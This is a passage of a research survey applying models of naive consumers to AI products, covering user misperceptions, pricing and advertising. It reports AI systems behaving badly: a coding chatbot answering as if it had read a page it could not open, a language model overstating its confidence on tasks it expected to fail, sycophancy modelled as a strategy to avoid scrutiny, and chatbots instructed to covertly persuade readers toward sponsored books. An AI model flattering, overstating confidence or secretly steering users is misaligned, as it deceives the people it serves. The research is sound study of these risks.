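Timing explains part of the difference. StubHub showed everyone the same information before they paid, but it changed what people bought only if they saw it while still comparing tickets. The Turkish messages arrived at arbitrary times, and customers had to remember them the next time their balance ran low. The card statements arrived after customers had borrowed, when the only decision left was how quickly to repay.

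The remedies also differed in how much the customer had to do. Someone who receives a phone alert can stop calling, but a newspaper subscriber who remembers that she wants to cancel still has to contact the publisher. Automatic cancellation removes that task. The rule on credit limit fees went further, because the bank had to persuade each customer to accept the fee. Both of these remedies protected even completely inattentive customers.

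Education requires the most effort from customers, and it can harm those it doesn't reach. Michael Kosfeld and Ulrich Schüwer studied this problem in a model of retail banking. In the earlier hotel example, teaching some of the naive guests raised the bill for those who remained naive and increased the wasted effort.

Suppose a regulator had instead capped the charge for extras at $10, which is what it costs a guest to avoid them. The room rate would rise to $90, and every guest would pay $100 with no wasted effort, just as when hotels price openly. Guests who were sophisticated all along would pay $10 more than before because they would lose their cross-subsidy.

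In that example the room rate rises to make up for the lost charge, and naive guests gain only because the cost is shared more evenly. Customers as a group can gain more if firms have trouble moving the charge elsewhere. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this requires that competition be imperfect, so that firms have profits to lose, and that customers partly overlook the fee. A bank that replaces an overlooked fee with a visible one of the same size will then lose customers. The credit card market apparently met both conditions, but the result varies even within banking. When the United States capped the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases, banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue, according to a study that Agarwal and colleagues cite. In Grubb and Osborne's simulation of the mobile-phone market, repricing left customers worse off than if they had never received the alerts.

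## What users get wrong about AI systems

A provider can profit from a mistake only if its customers make it. Of the four mistakes about AI products described earlier, the one about reliability has by far the most evidence. In surveys and interviews, people are more often suspicious than mistaken about whose interests a chatbot serves. Many people don't know what happens to the data they give up in exchange for a free product, but there is little evidence on whether they can predict their bills. The idea that people misjudge their future use of AI products is still an assumption, based on evidence from gyms, loans and newspapers.

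### Judging a model by one answer

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this guess the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). A person sees how model f answers question x′, and b is her estimate of the chance that f will answer another question, x, correctly.

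They use an example from mathematics to show how a more capable model can serve a user worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. She soon sees the first model's limits, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets ten right answers. The second model impresses her, so she gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right and ten wrong. If wrong answers do enough harm, she was better off with the weaker model.

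To measure these guesses, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task. They then trained a small language model to imitate the responses and used it to score eight larger ones, including GPT-4, on how well people could predict their answers. Before rescaling, the score for one question is

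y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. With α = 1, a person uses the model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong. With α = 99, she has to be 99% sure it is right. Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score when α was 1 (0.569) and the worst when α was 99 (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score when α was 99 (0.392).

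That difference is tiny, and the scores come from a simulation of people who had each seen only one answer. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The result shows that a model can become more capable without becoming easier to predict, but we can learn little from it about how often today's users are misled.

### When human difficulty is a poor guide

People seem to assume that problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. People solved 67% of them on average, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82%. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

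The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still judged problems by how hard they are for people. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, these participants rated ChatGPT's chance of solving it about 3.2 points lower. Another 222 participants, who predicted the results of a randomly chosen person, lowered their estimates by 6.5 points for the same increase. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

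Practice did not remove the error. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI system, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then assigned ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

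About half the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers as ChatGPT does, while the rest saw a neutral "black box". The human-like presentation made overuse more common. With it, 34% of participants gave the AI everything, compared with 15% for the black box, and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73%. However, the groups were small, and each overuser lost only about one right answer in 20.

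The same habit can also drive customers away from a provider. Most answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, were very useful, but Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, answers about where to install the seat or about baby food are both useless, but the one about baby food is stranger. Among parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more reasonable mistakes.

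### Expecting an AI to choose as people would

Some decisions, such as how much to give away, have no correct answer. For these, a user needs to know whether an AI system would choose what she wants. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment that tested whether 300 Americans could predict an AI system's choices. Participants first made nine choices with small sums at stake. They then predicted what a chatbot using GPT-4o would choose for a busy user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of its average choice.

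| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

He and colleagues scored the predictions from 0, if the average prediction matched people's own average choice, to 1, if it matched the AI's. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so participants greatly overestimated how much the AI's choices would resemble human ones. Even these scores are slightly too high, because predictions that differed from the human average in the wrong direction also raised them, as when participants expected the AI to bet more than people did and it bet far less.

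Participants also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more, although GPT-4o had no information about her. Across the nine decisions, this effect ranged from 1.5 to 4.9 for every ten. People who used AI more often did not predict its choices any better, but the experiment compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show whether a person improves with use. When 300 new participants predicted other people's choices, they projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

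This error leads people to hand over too many decisions, and He and colleagues show that an improvement in the AI can then leave them worse off. Suppose a woman's loss from a decision is the square of the distance by which it misses what she wants. A standard option gives her an average loss of 100, and she has no time to research a better one. An AI system would miss by 22, for a loss of 484, but she always thinks it misses by half as much as it does. She therefore expects a loss of 121 and keeps the standard option. An update then reduces the miss to 18. She now expects a loss of 81, so she hands over the decision and loses 324 instead of 100.

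The gap between what models choose and what people expect them to choose may shrink with newer models. He and colleagues think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto models will last longer, because people with different tastes will still make different predictions about the same answer.

### Features and sources

Users can also be wrong about what a product can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. They found 450 conversations in which the user seemed to expect something it could not do. The expectation involved web access in 221 of these, running code in 84, pictures or other non-text output in 62, and memory of an earlier conversation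 in eight.

The chatbot explicitly admitted a limit in only about a quarter of the web-access conversations. In others it replied as if it had read the page. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The chatbot guessed the column names, and when the program failed, it told the user to check the data.

The 450 cases don't measure how common such mistakes are, because the search could miss cases and some users may have been testing the chatbot. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so several of these beliefs would often be correct today. But features still vary between products, and a user who wrongly thinks an answer came from a web search may trust it too much.

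A real search can also create false confidence. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in a web browser. They tended to trust answers that came with links, usually without opening the links. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and took a link to be a reliable health-service source. The link led to Sage & Thyme, a course on talking to people in distress, but the student noticed this only when the interviewer asked what the page was about.

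### Presenting AI as a companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three short videos. Each video presented language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a different way: as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how much these systems have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups.

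A second study of 604 people, nine months later, confirmed this. Its results on whether people relied on a model's answers were mixed. The machine video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers, so a plain description may keep users more alert.

A higher rating is not always a mistake, since some chatbots do store information from earlier conversations. The studies used videos made by researchers. They show that a provider could influence what users believe about its product, but not that it would earn anything by doing so, because they did not test whether people would pay more for a companion.

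### Users who suspect the motive

Many users have theories about why chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users called sycophancy a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged and subscribing. Others blamed training methods that reward answers people like. The study did not test whether these theories are true.

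Some users had learned to detect flattery by proposing bad business ideas, rewording a question or asking a rival chatbot. About 8% of the discussions were about instructions to make ChatGPT less agreeable. Like the sophisticated hotel guests, these users put in some effort to avoid the problem. Others skipped over the compliments or moved to another product. One user realised too late that their confidence in a project had come from ChatGPT's praise, and abandoned it.

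Noshin and colleagues also estimate that positive and negative feelings about sycophancy each appeared in roughly 10% of discussions. Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters her and enjoys it is not naive. But these percentages come from word counts in posts the researchers found by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so they don't measure how many ChatGPT users in general are sophisticated.

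People are suspicious of advertising too. Several of the students who used Copilot wondered whether websites had paid to appear in its answers, but they saw links to Microsoft's own pages as normal business. In a survey of 48 people in April 2025, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that 56% expected ads in chatbot answers within a year and 65% considered them unacceptable. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. An Ipsos poll of American adults that month found that 63% would trust AI search results less if they contained ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*.

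These surveys measured expectations and attitudes, but none tested whether users knew how advertising differs between AI products. As of May 2026, ChatGPT could show ads below answers on its Free and Go plans, Google included them in its AI search summaries by default, and Claude had none, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Meta could use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads elsewhere on its platforms. Even a suspicious user may not notice paid steering in a particular answer.

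### Data, bills and future use

There is better evidence that users don't know what happens to their data. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts or police can demand chat records. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and offers a rival chatbot service, so it benefits from alarming results. The sample included people who don't use AI, but about a third of active users knew none of the six facts the survey asked about.

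Users can remain unaware of a setting that protects them when it is hard to find. All but five of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) did not know that they could refuse to let OpenAI train on their conversations. At the time, the simplest way to refuse also turned off the chat history. Users could refuse and keep their history by filling in a form, but the link to the form was in a help article. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), the British study *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025) found that few people used privacy controls and many misunderstood what opting out or deleting data would do.

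People do not always avoid risks they know about. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, who generally lacked confidence that their conversations would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. They may have decided that the help was worth the risk, which would not be a mistake.

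None of these studies had users predict how much they would spend on tokens, how often they would use a subscription, or when they would cancel it. AI providers already have the records needed to check such forecasts, as researchers did with payday borrowers' forecasts.

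## Models of AI providers facing naive users

The models of hotels, bank accounts and gyms apply to AI products with some changes that depend on how the provider charges. In 2026 researchers began to publish models of chatbots themselves, but most of these models' predictions are still untested.

### A free chatbot that steers its users

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a free chatbot costs its provider $2 a month per user. Sellers pay the provider to recommend their products. Naive users follow these recommendations without suspecting that anyone has paid for them, and each naive user earns the provider $5 a month. Sophisticated users compare products elsewhere before buying. This takes $1 worth of effort a month, and the provider earns nothing from them. If 60% of users are naive, the provider takes in an average of $3 a month per user and makes a profit of $1 per user.

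In the hotel market, competition led hotels to pass this kind of profit on to guests through lower room rates. But the chatbot is already free and its price can't fall below zero, so the provider keeps the $1.

Suppose a transparent rival accepts no money from sellers and charges $2 to cover its costs. Sophisticated users stay with the free chatbot because ignoring its recommendations costs them only $1. Naive users stay because the free chatbot looks cheaper. If the rival warns naive users, they learn to ignore the recommendations but still stay with the free chatbot, an example of the curse of debiasing.

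This depends on how hard the steering is to avoid. If avoiding it took $3 worth of effort, sophisticated users would move to the rival, and the free chatbot would earn $3 on each remaining user, all of them naive. A rival could then profit from warning these users, because a warned user would pay up to $3 for a transparent chatbot that costs $2 to run. If several transparent chatbots had already competed their price down to $2, however, none of them would gain from warning users.

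The price also depends on the share of users who are naive, α. The provider can offer the chatbot free as long as 5α is at least 2, meaning at least 40% of users are naive. Below 40%, competition sets the price at 2 − 5α, and the market works like the hotel's.

| Naive share | Monthly price | Profit per user | Steering survives if avoiding it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 | $1 | $2 |
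| 40% | $0 | $0 | $2 |
| 30% | $0.50 | $0 | $1.50 |
| 10% | $1.50 | $0 | $0.50 |

With $1 of effort, steering survives when 30% of users are naive but not when 10% are. The dividing line is 20%.

For real chatbots, the effort needed to avoid advertising depends on where it appears. Skipping a labelled advertisement below an answer takes almost no effort, but avoiding a paid recommendation inside the answer may mean checking every product the chatbot suggests. The model therefore implies that a transparent rival would find it hard to compete with a chatbot that labels its advertising, and easier to compete with one that secretly steers users, if users find out about the steering.

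The example also leaves out competition on quality. A provider that can't cut its price can offer more free messages or a better model, and this may use up the $1, so a provider could steer a great deal and still earn low profits. A provider may also choose to steer lightly because, as Balzer and Young argue, deeper exploitation prompts more people to learn. If raising revenue per naive user from $5 to $8 cut the naive share from 60% to 35%, average revenue per user would fall from $3 to $2.80.

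Advertising can leave some users worse off even when nobody is naive. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single provider that chooses the quality, advertising and price of every plan, for users who know what they are getting. Advertising revenue pays for useful service to some people who would otherwise get none, and some of them gain. Ad-free subscribers get the same service as before but pay more for it. The provider can charge them more because advertising makes the mid-range plans worse, which makes switching to a lower plan less attractive. A moderate limit on advertising can be better for users as a whole than either a ban or no limit.

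A higher price for the ad-free plan is therefore not evidence that users are naive, but it does affect the comparison with the transparent rival. When OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026, users could avoid ads by upgrading to a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. OpenAI offered both alternatives itself, and it has less reason than a competitor to make them attractive.

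### Sycophancy and the way users check answers

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that training rewards it, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that sycophancy can also be advantageous when agreement itself is not rewarded.

In one model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, perhaps by quoting its score on a mathematics test. A user with a question about her house doesn't know whether the AI is as reliable on that subject, and the company wants her to think it is. The company chooses in advance a rule for how the AI turns its evidence into answers. The user knows this rule and judges from each answer how likely the AI is to be as reliable as advertised.

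Suppose a user expects a new kitchen to add $20,000 to the value of her house, and the AI finds evidence that points to $30,000. An AI as reliable as advertised would give that evidence a weight of 97% and answer $29,700. Her AI is less reliable on this subject and should give the evidence a weight of only 30%, so its honest answer is $23,000. The weights come from Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example. An answer closer to her $20,000 estimate than $23,000 is sycophantic, and one further from her estimate is exaggerated.

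Let t be the distance between the honest answer and what the user expected, and r the distance between the answer she actually gets and what she expected. She checks it with probability q(r). The company's loss of credibility is

D + D₀ × E[q(r)] + E[q(r) × (r − t)²] / 2v

where E is the average over all answers.

- D measures how much the overall pattern of answers differs from that of an AI as reliable as advertised. Such an AI trusts its evidence and gives bolder answers, so timid ones count against the company.
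- The second term is the cost of being checked. A weaker AI's answers tend to land further from the truth even when they are honest, and each check costs the company D₀ on average.
- The third term is the extra cost of distortion. Moving an answer away from the honest one makes it miss by more when the user checks. Here v is the uncertainty that an AI as good as advertised would still have, so a distortion does more damage when the company has advertised high reliability.

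If the user checks every answer equally often, the company can't change the second term. The first term increases with bolder answers, and the third barely penalises a small exaggeration because it depends on the square of the distortion. The company therefore always exaggerates. With the weights above, the kitchen estimate that is best for the company is roughly $25,400 if the user never checks, $23,600 if she checks a quarter of all answers, and $23,200 if she checks every one.

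But people may check surprising answers more often than answers close to their own view, in which case the second term gives the company a reason to agree with them. If checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an unsurprising answer to about a quarter for a very surprising one. The company shifts about 85% of answers towards the user's view and exaggerates the rest, which are the most surprising.

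This user knows the company's rule and draws the right conclusions from it, so she isn't naive in the usual sense. If she only wants an accurate number, her habit of checking surprising answers more is a mistake. She should check them less, because they are more likely to come from a reliable AI. Checking them more makes sense if errors in them hurt her more, for example because her employer blames her only when she departs from the usual practice.

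The model also predicts that sycophancy fades on topics where the AI is nearly as reliable as advertised, and on those where it knows almost nothing, because there it has to exaggerate to look informed. For a given level of knowledge, advertising very high reliability makes sycophancy more common. Cheng and Reshidi conclude that no longer rewarding agreement in training would leave the incentive for sycophancy in place, and that checking every answer equally would only replace sycophancy with exaggeration.

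The example's numbers depend on checks being extremely revealing. The average check of an honest answer divides the user's odds that the AI is as good as advertised by nearly 15,000. A real user who looks up a second opinion learns much less than the exact truth. Cheng and Reshidi argue that imperfect checks would still give a weaker AI a reason to avoid scrutiny, but that reason could be much smaller.

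### Users who underestimate flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, formally model how sycophancy affects users. In the model, an AI sees some evidence and shifts its message by an amount b towards whatever the user already favours. The user expects a shift of b̂, subtracts it, and averages the corrected message with her own view, giving the message weight w.

Suppose two people each have $100 to invest. One is inclined to put $70 into shares and the other $30. The evidence supports investing $50, but the AI shifts its advice by $10 toward each person's inclination, so it recommends $60 to the first and $40 to the second. Both give the corrected advice a weight of one half.

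If they expect the shift, both work out that the evidence points to $50, and they invest $60 and $40. They would have done the same with an AI that didn't flatter them at all. If they are naive and expect no shift, they invest $65 and $35. In general, when the two start a distance g apart, advice changes the gap between them by

w × [2(b − b̂) − g]

A negative result means that advice brings users' choices closer together. The gap shrinks from $40 to $20 if users expect the flattery and to $30 if they don't. The AI would have to shift its advice by more than $20 to push even naive users' choices further apart, because its messages still contain real evidence.

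Users can't know exactly how sycophantic each answer is. If they estimate the sycophancy correctly on average, they subtract too much from a blunt answer and too little from a flattering one, and these errors cancel out over many answers. Such users still react when a particular AI flatters them more than they are used to. Unpredictable flattery also hurts them by making the advice less informative, so they rightly give it less weight. If the AI's own error and the user's initial uncertainty were equally large, adding an equally large variation in flattery would lower w from one half to one third.

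This model assumes that the AI leans towards the user, but the provider earns nothing from sycophancy. It therefore explains who is misled but not why a company would want to mislead them. It also covers only a single message, whereas *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates longer conversations in which users know that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how much. These users spiral into confident false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting ones, but they still can. They quickly become sceptical of a very sycophantic chatbot, so a more moderate one can be harder to detect.

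*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that has a financial motive to increase engagement and tells users whether they need support. Suppose, for example, that a woman needs support on 20 days out of 100 and will chat only if she thinks the chance that she needs it is at least 50%. An honest chatbot would get 20 conversations. One that also raised false alarms on 20 of her good days would get 40, and she would still be right to respond, because half of the alarms would be real. If she demanded an 80% chance, the chatbot could raise only five false alarms and still get her to respond. Her scepticism therefore makes its messages more honest. If she naively believed every alarm, the chatbot could raise one every day.

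### Flat fees, allowances and metered use

Someone who subscribes to a chatbot to learn Spanish is like a gym member, and a flat fee gives her the equivalent of free visits. A companion chatbot that someone enjoys in the evening and regrets the next day is more like the members' bar, so the theory predicts that the provider will charge little or nothing at first, then charge more for each message than it costs to provide.

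A single customer can use much more of an AI service than of a gym. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a day of ordinary use costs the provider $1. A subscriber who expects to use it on 20 days but uses it on only four leaves the provider with $16. Another subscriber runs automated tasks day and night, which cost the provider $60, so it loses $40. The provider needs two and a half of the light users to cover its loss on one heavy user.

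Large differences of this sort do seem to exist. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) compares capped AI plans to insurance, in which light users pay for heavy ones. It cites a subscriber to Anthropic's Max plan whose usage came to about $1,800 in two days when a configuration error sent it through metered billing. Caswell (2026) reports in *'The math doesn't work'* that the research firm SemiAnalysis found a very large discount on computing for heavy ChatGPT and Claude subscribers. Such figures usually value the computing at metered prices, which are higher than the provider's costs.

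Light users aren't necessarily naive, since some may pay for the freedom to use the service heavily in a busy month. Even if every subscriber forecast their usage correctly, a flat fee would encourage waste, because a heavy user has no reason to avoid a task that is worth ten cents to him and costs the provider a dollar.

Heavy use costs an AI provider money, whereas a newspaper loses nothing when a subscriber reads more. A provider that charges a flat fee saves money when subscribers use it less, so it has little reason to prolong their conversations and even less to remind idle subscribers to cancel. It can also cap usage, or charge extra for use beyond an allowance.

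When a plan includes an allowance, customers can also make the mistake of underestimating how much their use varies. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month for 100 credits, and each extra credit costs 40 cents. A customer expects to use 100 credits every month but alternates between 50 and 150. She predicted her average use correctly, but she pays an average of $30 a month instead of $20. A plan that charged 20 cents for every credit would have cost her $20 a month on average.

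Metered pricing without an allowance is already the most common arrangement on the AI price pages examined in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), at 41% in September 2026. It stops light users from subsidizing heavy users, but it has no built-in spending limit. The provider gains from long answers and from tasks that use more tokens than the customer expected. It could also gain by overstating the token count, which customers usually can't verify.

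### Subscriptions, reputation and switching

A provider that already earns money from a subscriber has more to lose by steering her. Suppose she brings in $15 a month after costs and is likely to stay for ten more months, or $150 in total. Steering her for a month earns $5, so it loses money if it raises the chance that she leaves by more than about 3 percentage points. The free chatbot in the first example would lose $2 a month on each user if it didn't steer, so it has no such income to protect. The risk of losing a subscriber restrains the provider only if she would notice the steering or hear about it.

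Concern for its reputation may not stop an AI agent from overstating its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports how confident it is. Honest reporting can't last in this model, because a user who trusted the reports completely would blame every failure on bad luck, and the agent could overstate its confidence without hurting its reputation. An agent that cares enough about immediate fees always overstates its confidence.

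Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this behaviour would eliminate 68% of what users could gain from delegating. Users who understood how the agent reported could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information users needed. As in Cheng and Reshidi's model, the incentive to look reliable isn't enough to keep answers honest.

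Many users can put the same question to another chatbot in seconds, but this protects them from steering only if they realise that they have a reason to leave. Competition on visible prices is also strong. In June 2026, for example, Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). But models of naive buyers also predict such price cuts, since firms compete on the price that buyers compare.

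### AI assistants that reveal other firms' charges

AI may also protect naive consumers from other companies. An assistant can read a rental contract, add up the fees and cancel an unwanted extra with almost no effort from the user. In the hotel model, this would help guests who had an assistant but could raise the room rate for naive guests who didn't, as the consumer group's campaign did.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a simulated car-rental market in which language models played the renters, the assistants and six sellers. The contract included a refuelling fee, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves, and a preselected extra that an assistant could cancel online. Half of the renters received an assistant.

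Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day when sellers' behaviour was held fixed. Once sellers could respond, they lowered their fees and raised the daily rate by $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70. Making sure that the renter got a car accounted for $3.70 of that. A simpler model with fixed rules had predicted that people without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day, but they paid only $0.40 more, which may be due to chance. Sellers couldn't tell who had an assistant, so when they dropped a fee, they dropped it for everyone.

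The simulated renters read the terms unusually often, on about 83% of days, whereas Huang and Xiao cite field data in which at most 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. In another version, with renters who never read the terms, those without assistants paid $5.60 more, although that estimate is imprecise. Sellers could also defeat the assistants by requiring renters to cancel by phone, which cut the share of timely cancellations from 97% to at most 13%. Huang and Xiao cite some support from a real market, a field experiment in which a shopping tool that showed full prices eliminated most of the overcharge from late-revealed fees for its users.

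Helping buyers choose more accurately doesn't guarantee that consumers end up better off. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulates a market with two sellers. AI buyers with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% when they saw verified total prices instead. But once sellers adjusted their strategies, consumers did better with the verified prices, at least in the worst outcome for consumers. That advantage was uncertain and disappeared in some resampled versions of the market.

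All of this assumes that the assistant works for the user. An assistant that earns commissions from some sellers has good reason to expose other sellers' hidden fees, but less reason to expose those of the sellers that pay it. It would then unshroud only part of the market, and it would shroud its own add-on.

### Predictions by revenue model

| Revenue model | Mistake that pays | Prediction | Evidence against it |
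|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and commissions | Taking paid recommendations for neutral ones | More steering where commissions are high and comparison is difficult | Recommendations stay the same when a seller starts paying |
| Flat subscription | Overestimating future use, or expecting to cancel promptly | Automatic renewal, caps on heavy use and few reminders to idle subscribers | Providers voluntarily stop charging people who don't use the service |
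| Allowance or metered use | Underestimating use or how much it varies | High charges beyond the allowance, longer answers and no spending limit by default | Providers warn customers early and stop at a limit unless told otherwise |
| Any model that depends on looking reliable | Checking only surprising answers | More sycophancy on topics where the AI falls moderately short of what the company advertises | Sycophancy is the same on all topics, or vanishes when training stops rewarding agreement |

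Comparing companies is a weak test, because their users and models differ as well as their sources of revenue. A better test compares the free and paid plans of one company. If subscription income restrains steering, the same AI should recommend sponsored products more often on the free plan than on the paid one in response to identical questions. Equal steering on both plans would suggest that the company doesn't expect subscribers to notice.

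## Experiments on paid recommendations in chatbots

Outside researchers have built their own shopping assistants from commercial models and told them to favour a sponsor, because they can't switch a provider's commissions on and off to see whether its answers change. Such instructions come from the operator, the company that puts a model into a product, and users normally can't see them.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

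*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each participant chose one book, which they expected to receive free, from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The software treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one chatbot group, the chatbot also put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade participants to choose the sponsored book. One of these three groups saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label beside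 each promoted product. In another, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its attempts to persuade.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
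| Chat, persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. With search placement, readers did not pick sponsored books significantly more often than that. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference either, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. If about 27% of readers would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, the sales pitch persuaded nearly half of the rest. The five models did not differ significantly.

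After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most failures came from not noticing any bias. In the group that faced open persuasion without a label, 80% of the books named by people who had noticed a bias were sponsored. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, participants reported bias about as often as in the groups where it made no pitch.

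Users chose sponsored options about a third less often when the chatbot hid its sales pitch. An operator that wanted to keep its users unsuspecting would therefore face the trade-off in Balzer and Young's model between taking more from each naive customer and keeping more customers naive.

The chatbots rarely lied. They used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all sponsored books and few others, related the sponsored books to the reader's tastes, and wrote about 67 more words on each. They also played down the other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the others, and this link was stronger than the link for any kind of praise. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation. But if playing down the other books causes much of the effect,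 a ban on false claims would not prevent most of the steering.

### Whether the readers lost anything

The experiment measured how far a chatbot can redirect a choice, not how much harm it does. Sponsorship was random among books that matched the reader's request, so a sponsored book was on average as suitable as the others on display. A reader who chose one lost only the difference in value between it and the book she would otherwise have chosen. Real sponsors don't pay at random. Some pay because their product is good but little known, and others because it is overpriced, which leaves plenty of money for commissions.

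Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much participants valued their book by letting them swap it for $1. Those who had faced persuasion were no more likely to swap than the others. This is weak evidence that they had chosen well, because a naive buyer is content with a poor choice while she still believes the pitch.

Participants' decisions after the debriefing are more informative, because by then they knew which books the system had promoted. In the open persuasion group, about 17% of those who had first kept their book now took the dollar. That left 32.4% of the whole group keeping the book, almost the same as in the search group. Most people who had first kept their book still kept it after the debriefing, but they were a minority from the start, since nearly two-thirds of all participants had chosen $1 over a book they had just picked out.

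The steering did no detectable harm by this test, but the test is coarse. A reader steered from a book she values at $6 to one she values at $3 loses half the value and still turns down the dollar. The debriefing also didn't fairly describe the books the chatbot had passed over. And readers were choosing one free book, so they had little reason to check the advice. They might be more careful when choosing a laptop or a pension, where they would also have more to lose.

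### Labels and warnings

The warning and label lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so a useful effect remains possible. Even a 15.2-point fall would have left 46% of readers choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also less reliable because the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February.

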